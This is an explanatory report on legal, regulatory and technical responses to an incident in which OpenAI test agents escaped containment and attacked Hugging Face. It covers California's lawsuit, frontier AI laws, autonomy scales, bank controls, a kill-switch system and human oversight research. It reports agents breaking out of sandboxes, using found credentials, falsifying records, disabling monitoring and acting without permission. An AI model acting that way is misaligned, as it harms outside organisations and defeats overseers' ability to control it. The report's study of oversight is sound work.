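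U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September. Companies do not have to answer a senator's letter, but a Senate committee can subpoena those that refuse to cooperate.

The FTC has more direct powers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel documents and testimony from executives (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The investigation is the only one of these inquiries known to cover the industry rather than mainly OpenAI, so it is the most likely to show whether OpenAI was unusually careless. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

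### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, four months after the attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims most fully.

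The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It matters less here that no customer used the research model, because the company's public statements about its testing can themselves be deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had already got out.

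The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. California argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value.

The first claim looks safer. OpenAI conceded in its own report that leaders missed the warning signs, so much of the dispute will probably be about what the company had told the public and whether that was misleading. The nuisance claim would require a court to stretch an old idea. A California appeal court accepted a similar argument against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. OpenAI could also point out that the damage in July was limited and fell on a few companies. California's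 case depends more on possible future harm, and a judge would have to decide how much of it makes a nuisance.

#### The 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had known of only a few such cases. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure counts cases that OpenAI itself reported, and most may have been small, so it does not show that there were 80 comparable attacks, as Bonta's wording suggests. Most of the agent incidents in METR's catalogue are also minor.

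Some of the other allegations in California's complaint against OpenAI sound serious. The complaint alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If that account is accurate, METR's earlier finding that no agent in its catalogue had effectively disabled its monitors is less reassuring. The press accounts do not say how long the monitoring was off or what the agents did during that time.

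#### What the state wants

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations and held both named defendants liable for all of them, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person it reached, as a separate violation.

California also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But its request for an injunction would have the greatest practical effect. This court order would make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If California wins the injunction, a judge could punish OpenAI for running an unsafe internal test even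 if no model ever reached the public, which goes much further than any other American response so far.

The judge would need a way to tell whether a test environment was secure. OpenAI's assurances would not be enough, because its agents broke out of environments that it had repaired in the summer. The court could order independent testers to make regular attempts to break out. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in September, but under a court order an outsider would judge the result. Until there is a settlement or a ruling, the suit does not oblige OpenAI to change anything, and such cases can take years.

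OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had added. The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, because Claude models also broke into real organisations, but it challenges the state's choice of target more than it defends OpenAI's conduct. The cases also differ, because OpenAI continued testing after its staff had seen agents get out.

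Much of California's complaint relies on things that OpenAI reported or published itself, so other companies may conclude that they should write down less. A court could reduce that risk by treating quick disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty, and a law requiring every company to report would largely remove it. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Laws written for frontier AI

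Both of Bonta's claims rest on general laws, although California already had a law on frontier AI. That law and similar laws in New York and the European Union bind the largest developers.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty for the largest developers | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety plan | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
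| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws work mainly through transparency. They let each company write its own safety plan and then require it to follow that plan. They are stronger than the White House Accord because a state can penalise a company that ignores its plan, but they do not set a minimum level of safety for models.

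California's law requires a developer's plan to cover the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. But the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured no one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

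Some of the July agents might fit the second definition, because they disguised a few of their actions during a test of hacking skill rather than honesty. But California would have to prove the link to a catastrophe on that scale. The older Unfair Competition Law doesn't require that proof, which may be one reason Bonta relied on it. The requirement also suggests that lawmakers who were thinking of mass casualties did not plan for a large, autonomous attack that did limited harm.

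The European Commission has the widest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A fine of 3% of turnover would also cost a large developer far more than the American penalties.

Those powers may not cover an incident like the one in July. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. That exclusion seems to apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

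There are two arguments that the Act does apply. The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The Act also tells developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from their "development", which would make little sense if it did not apply before release. A court may eventually have to decide how this duty fits with the exclusion. If the exclusion prevails, a company could run a dangerous model in its own laboratory for months, and the Commission could not stop it.

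### Why investigators moved before Congress

An attorney general can send a letter or subpoena on their own authority under existing laws, whereas a federal statute needs both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. This partly explains why attorneys general responded faster than Congress, but not why Congress had still passed no legislation in response more than four months after the attack.

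When the agents attacked Hugging Face, state lawyers also had open investigations of OpenAI and a legal theory they could adapt. This fits Birkland's finding that a sudden event mostly helps people who already have a proposal. On 12 June, before the attack, a coalition that included New York and Colorado had subpoenaed OpenAI about user data, the safety of minors and advertising, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm that its chatbot had allegedly done to users. In one of these suits, Florida claims that ChatGPT is both a defective product and a public nuisance, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*.

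Congress had several proposals to consider. In September Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked it to regulate large AI models immediately. On 30 November Dario Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block the training or release of a model. That day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. VandeHei and Allen observe that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first public appeal.

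The main obstacle to legislation is probably President Trump, who has said that restrictions would "stifle" AI and prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing". His administration sees AI development as a contest with China. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, took part in the September meeting that produced the accord and afterwards described its commitments to the public, so the House leadership does not seem eager to go further than the president. Party loyalty is only part of the explanation, since the first 15 attorneys general to act were also Republicans. They could pursue one company over one incident without taking a position on Trump's approach to the industry.

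Another argument against legislating doesn't depend on Trump. Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a law benefits the companies it is supposed to control because they shaped it. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up may not be able to afford. Ferguson has similarly warned against using safety concerns to build a "moat" that keeps competitors out. Both men want the government to enforce existing law instead.

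Lawmakers can meet much of Sacks's objection by exempting small companies. California, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such an exemption could miss small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which also worry safety advocates. But the incidents of 2026 weaken Sacks's objection, because nearly all the known cases came from a few very large companies. A law limited to those companies would have covered the events that led people to demand one.

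A drawback of relying on existing law is that it mostly works after the harm. An attorney general can punish a company for a break-in or for lying about its precautions, but it is much harder to use a general law to make a company take precautions before anything has gone wrong. A court could do little to remedy an irreversible catastrophe.

A federal law might also weaken existing rules. Bonta has asked Congress to act, but he says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, so he presumably wants national rules that states can add to. A president who prefers self-policing would have more reason to sign a law that replaced the state rules with a single, milder standard, which could leave the largest developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

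## How is an AI agent's freedom to act cut back?

An organisation that worries about an AI agent can restrict it without giving it up. It can limit which systems the agent can reach, how long it runs and what credentials (such as passwords and access keys) it holds. It can also require a person's approval for certain actions and make sure someone can stop the agent quickly. Each limit is set separately, so an agent that needs approval for every payment may still be able to read every customer's file.

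### A scale of autonomy

Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user.

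| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs consent | Approve or refuse |
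| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request to research generative AI's effect on the US economy. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and might do the data analysis themselves. At level 4, the agent chooses its own sources and data, and mainly asks the user for passwords and for approval of the report's format.

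The model and its tools are the same at every level in this example because Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a bank transfer is no easier to reverse if a manager approved it.

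The scale is therefore a good guide to when an agent needs approval, but it covers little of what the agent can access. A lower level can also make an agent seem safer than it is. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does it alone. They thought level 5 might be justified in a closed environment, where an agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. OpenAI's July tests relied on this isolation, which failed.

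### What banks changed

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized American banks have tightened control over agents they built themselves. Banks were already blocking other companies' agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. After the attack on Hugging Face, several set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, although no bank had suffered such an incident.

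The banks' new measures cover most of the ways to limit an agent. The banks are separating agents from critical systems, restricting agents' credentials and activities, and limiting how long agents can run. They are also isolating the environments where they test agents from the systems that run daily business.

The News' *US banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* describes banks treating agents more like employees, with defined permissions for each agent. Banks are studying how to detect an agent that uses a human employee's credentials. They are also putting activity records further out of agents' reach so that agents cannot alter them. Both steps address behaviour seen in July, when OpenAI's agents used credentials they had found online and some practised falsifying their records.

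This evidence comes from anonymous sources, and some of the measures, including the limit on working time, have only one source. Some of the controls existed before July, and banks have since tested or extended them. Nobody has published how many agents the new rules affect or whether the rules have prevented any harm.

### A loan agent before and after

Suppose an AI agent at a bank processes 400 loan applications a day. It reads each application, checks the applicant's income and credit record, decides whether to approve the loan, and pays out the money if it does.

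| Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All customer records and the payment system | Only the file for the current application |
| Approval | None | A person decides all refusals and large loans; a separate system pays out |
| Running time | Indefinite | Ends with each application |
| Credentials | A loan officer's login | Its own login, which expires when the job ends |
| Stopping | Technicians must find and end each process | One switch cuts off the agent, and staff take over |

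The limits move the agent from roughly level 5 to level 4 on the scale by Feng and colleagues. If it malfunctions, it can no longer read the whole customer database or send money anywhere. But the limits do not improve its judgement. If it misreads incomes and grants small loans to people who can't repay them, those loans still go through until somebody notices the pattern.

Approvals take staff time. Suppose 80 of the 400 applications now go to a person, who needs six minutes for each. That is eight hours of work, or one full-time reviewer. To have a person approve all 400, the bank would need five reviewers. If it kept only one, that reviewer would have 72 seconds per application, and the approval would be a much weaker check.

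Switching off the agent also creates work for employees. If an employee needs 30 minutes to process an application without the agent, a day's applications take 200 hours, which requires 25 people. A bank that has moved those people to other jobs will hesitate to switch the agent off, particularly when it isn't sure that anything is wrong. Real banks seem to be aware of this problem. According to The News, they are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt all three.

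### How fast can someone stop an agent?

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping AI models anywhere in its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. If the job involves an agent, it must also have an approved safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A person or a monitoring system can stop the job by withdrawing that permission, and the model then produces nothing more for it.

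OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because that software is fairly uniform, whereas researchers constantly rewrite the code for their experiments. Control Room can therefore cut off a job whose code is faulty. If Control Room fails, every job that depends on it loses access to its model until the service returns. This cautious design means that one technical fault could halt a lot of harmless research.

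According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output stops 35 seconds or less after a decision to intervene. The system takes this long because it stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. But the 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. When an OpenAI agent queried an outside chatbot in September, staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* (in French). Control Room could have cut most of that delay, but it would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI took twelve days to learn what its agents were doing.

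One way to save time is to let a machine make the decision. OpenAI already uses a second model to monitor its most advanced models during training, and in sufficiently serious cases this monitor can stop a job without waiting for a person. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading automatically after a steep price fall. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that people at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. If they are right, the case for automation is strong. A false alarm during training also does fairly little harm, since researchers can usually restart an experiment.

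Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a research program may keep running after Control Room cuts off its model. Banks are reviewing broader "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created.

Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. The company has separate ways to take down models that customers use. No independent body has published a test of the 35-second figure, and OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

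### The federal guide for developers

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. On 30 April, before the attack on Hugging Face, security agencies from the United States and four allies had already advised organisations to introduce agents in stages, with close monitoring and human oversight, according to Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*. That advice predates the October guide, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the first government effort to advise designers and users on reducing the risks of agents. The October guide is new mainly because it deals with agents that overstep during training and testing.

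The guide defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits on its task or undermine human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. If an attacker uses hidden instructions to trick an agent, the guide treats the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not count as incidents. This resembles the distinction between loss of control and misuse.

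The practices cover incidents from preparation to reporting. Before a test, developers should give an agent access only to what its task requires, a principle called least privilege. They should block all network connections except those on an approved list, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should have a policy for shutting agents down when they act unexpectedly and when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

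Before restarting an agent, the developer should confirm that its monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. This is a useful condition because staff can test each item. Under the guide, work should also start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This condition is much looser, since leaders under commercial pressure may be satisfied too easily. But to meet it, a company's leaders would have to know about the risk, unlike OpenAI's incident-response leaders when testing resumed in July.

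Developers can ignore the guide without penalty. TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the guide also offers little to organisations that agents might attack. By his count, four developers disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and in about half of them the actions reached an outside party. His company stands to gain from the extra protection he recommends, but he is right that Hugging Face was not training or testing an agent when OpenAI's agents reached it. The guide does ask developers to share incident details with the public as early as feasible, which could help later victims.

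### What the limits cost

OpenAI has been the most open about the costs of tighter controls, saying that meeting its new security standards for research has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that the 20% computing overhead applies only to the work being monitored. The company's total costs therefore rise by less than 20%. TechSpot reports that the monitoring is compulsory for tool-using reinforcement learning and tests with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools.

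Banks have published no comparable figures. One of Reuters' sources said that the Hugging Face attack discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. If so, banks are still doing some work more slowly than they would with those models, and nobody is likely to measure the lost time.

Limits also block harmless work. An agent that can visit only approved websites cannot use a good source that nobody thought to approve, and an agent whose session ends after an hour may have to abandon a job that needs two. An organisation can't easily tell whether a limit is too tight unless it counts how much harmless work the limit blocks.

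### Who is responsible under existing law?

In Britain, regulators have told organisations that they remain responsible for the agents they deploy and must comply with existing rules, according to Poultney (2026). The regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications, which cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), set out their position in a statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). It concerns personal agents, which shop or deal with businesses on a user's behalf.

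According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators asked businesses to consider how people will give an agent permission to act, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how a customer can put it right. They did not set a maximum level of autonomy. Consumers seem to want tight limits on spending. In a survey from a later DRCF report, which the law firm cites, 66% trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

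Financial firms have more specific duties. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority expects them to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and which controls they need. A firm and its senior managers stay responsible even if another company built the agent. Because managers may personally have to answer for an agent, they have a good reason to ask what it can access.

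An agent can also gain autonomy after a regulator or customer has looked at it. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the British regulators said that firms should check later changes to a product against the rules. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that an update can change an agent's legal position by adding a source of data, allowing a new action or reducing human oversight. Feng and colleagues had proposed a similar safeguard, in which an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and the developer would renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change.

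#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further by legally requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, so the loan agent in the example would probably count if it served customers in the EU. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

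As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

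A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision, so a bank could let its agent grant small loans alone, provided that trained staff could monitor it and step in. The duty does not apply yet, and the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Because it covers systems for particular high-risk uses, it may not have applied to the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

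It is harder to ensure that people can do what the law requires. A bank can install a stop button and train its staff to recognise automation bias, but knowing about the bias may not keep them from relying too much on the system.

### Do people check what they approve?

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green raised this problem before AI agents were in wide use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most people could not perform the oversight the policies expected of them. He also argued that such policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human reviewer appears to make them safe. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that reviewer instead of the officials who chose the system. Green wanted agencies, before using an algorithm, to produce evidence that people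 could oversee it properly.

His evidence mostly concerned systems that give a person one recommendation at a time, such as a risk score for a judge. An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, which makes careful review even harder. Feng and colleagues list the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for level 4 agents.

Research on people who use agents is still limited. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and people could intervene at both stages. Their involvement could help when the plan was good. But they too easily trusted plans that looked plausible and were wrong, even though human approval is meant to catch such mistakes.

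Anthropic has much larger numbers from its own coding agent, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That could be sensible, but it depends on the user noticing problems in time.

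Anthropic also reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93% of the requests it shows them. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test would mix dangerous requests with ordinary ones and count how many people refused the dangerous ones. Programmers who can read the agent's code can also probably judge its requests better than most people could.

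An approval step only works if the agent asks for approval. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it sometimes continued without permission. It is safer for the surrounding software to block an action until a person agrees, because the limit then doesn't depend on the model's judgement of when to ask.

The available evidence favours having agents ask people for approval less often, and about decisions that matter more. Anthropic said in 2025 that sandboxing Claude Code had cut approval requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely within set boundaries and had to ask only before crossing them. A bank could similarly reserve its reviewers for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, and give them enough time to read each case.

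## What happened when institutions restricted a technology before any disaster?

In the past fifty years, scientists and governments have restricted several technologies to prevent harm that had not yet happened. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under strict rules, which the US government relaxed within a few years as the danger began to seem small. Governments eventually lifted their restrictions on dangerous virus research, strong encryption and genetically modified crops too, but the arguments over those technologies have lasted much longer.

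### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different organisms. They put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, which copied it as they multiplied. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and some scientists feared that bacteria carrying genes for a toxin, a tumour virus or resistance to antibiotics could escape from a laboratory and spread.

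Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned one of the experiments that caused alarm. His group wanted to know whether *E. coli* would take up genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other scientists and dropped the experiment in early 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Many researchers in this field had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs, so they were slow to see the danger.

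In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers, including two who had developed the new techniques, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could infect bacteria. The halt was to last until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study the risks and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

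The signers had a plausible argument but no accident to cite. Many of them wanted to do the experiments themselves, which made their warning more credible. Even so, some Europeans suspected the Americans might be using the halt to keep a promising field to themselves.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while at the highest they worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out. For riskier experiments, they also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.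 They were to postpone some experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

The statement called for strict initial standards, which scientists would change as they learned more about the risks. It also listed what they needed to find out, including whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether added DNA helps them do so.

#### A vote in Cambridge

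NIH issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976. That evening, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded public hearing on Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for this research. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two strictest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts.

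The city then gave the question to a board of residents, none of whom had done biological research. They included a physician and a nun who worked as a nurse. The city manager, Sullivan (1976), asked them to consider whether the research might harm public health. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions.

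The council adopted their advice in February 1977. *City Council Approves DNA Research*, a newspaper report from the time, says the city allowed experiments up to the second-strictest level of containment, but only with weakened bacteria, and set up a five-member committee to oversee them. According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge also went further than NIH by requiring safety training and putting laboratory technicians on the universities' review boards. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the residents' work.

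This moratorium worked well largely because the city used the time to answer a narrow question. The board had a few months to do so, and the council accepted its answer even though several councillors had wanted to stop the research.

#### Did the rules follow the evidence?

NIH's first major revision of its recombinant DNA guidelines took effect in January 1979. It mainly eased the rules for work with *E. coli*, because no such experiment had caused any known harm, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. American and European virologists had also met in January 1978 and concluded that putting a virus's DNA into bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. After the 1979 revision, NIH updated the guidelines about every three months.

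Scientists also tested part of the fear directly. The European Molecular Biology Organization arranged an experiment with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Researchers joined its DNA to bacterial DNA and measured how well the combinations infected mouse cells. None was as infective as the viral DNA alone, and most were much less so.

But EMBO didn't have these results until 1980, after NIH had relaxed its rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO had been pressing for looser rules since 1977, and that Americans worried about falling behind because Europeans were already doing experiments that NIH still barred. So evidence, experience and competition all shaped the rules. Relaxing them turned out to be right, but the competitive pressure would have been much the same if the danger had been real.

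Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the fears of 1975 "greatly overstated". As a precaution, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg budgeted about 5 million German marks (around $2 million) for a high-containment building. It began work there in 1979, and by November 1980 nobody had asked to use the strictest level, although researchers crowded into the rest. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working time for two years. This money and time were small compared with the harm of an epidemic, so on the two-error calculation the precautions were reasonable even though the danger proved slight.

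#### Who should have decided?

Critics of the Asilomar conference object that the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided how safe those experiments had to be. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw the same conflict of interest at NIH, which paid for most of the research it was regulating. The scientists were also not always the right experts on technical questions. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, who attended, said a year later that most participants knew almost nothing about how *E. coli* causes disease.

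The conference also set aside larger questions, such as whether people should alter human genes, and its statement deals almost entirely with laboratory safety. The organisers knew about these questions, because Berg had corresponded with a bioethicist about them and had included the social implications of genetic engineering in a 1973 meeting, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Groups of radical scientists wanted the public to help decide which research to pursue at all, while more moderate reformers thought that scientists should lead because they understood the risks.

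Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Regulation of Science* that the history of the NIH guidelines shows researchers can regulate themselves effectively. Experiments could help answer a narrow question about containment. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because NIH could revise them easily and enforce them by withdrawing a laboratory's funding. Congress passed none of the twelve bills its members introduced on the subject between 1976 and 1979. If it had written the 1976 rules into law, each later change might have needed another vote.

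Flexible rules and public involvement turned out to be compatible. Britain's oversight group included representatives of the public and of laboratory staff from the start. NIH added lay members to its committee in 1978, and Fredrickson, who had been reluctant, came to think they eased the political tension. The need for flexibility is therefore a good argument against a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving the public out.

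### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Some virologists deliberately make a virus deadlier or better at spreading, partly to learn which natural changes would warn of a pandemic. This work is a type of gain-of-function research. It became controversial in 2011, when a US advisory board at first opposed full publication of two studies of modified bird flu. In 2014 a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of government staff to anthrax, made the danger of an escape seem more real, although nothing had escaped from these experiments.

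That October the US government stopped releasing money for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. HHS, the federal health department, said the goal was to assess the risks and write a new policy for funding such work. The pause therefore had a condition for ending, but officials could meet it by finishing the policy document.

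NIH lifted the pause on funding gain-of-function research after more than three years, on 19 December 2017, the same day HHS published a framework for reviewing proposals. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that a panel of independent experts would assess the safety, benefits and ethics of each risky project before HHS considered it. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the change but still had questions, such as how researchers should publish dangerous results.

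ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the HHS office that handles emergency preparedness, lists four projects that went through the new review. The pause had stopped two of them, and their researchers had to spend their funding on other parts of their work. So few reviews might mean that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or that officials applied the definition too narrowly.

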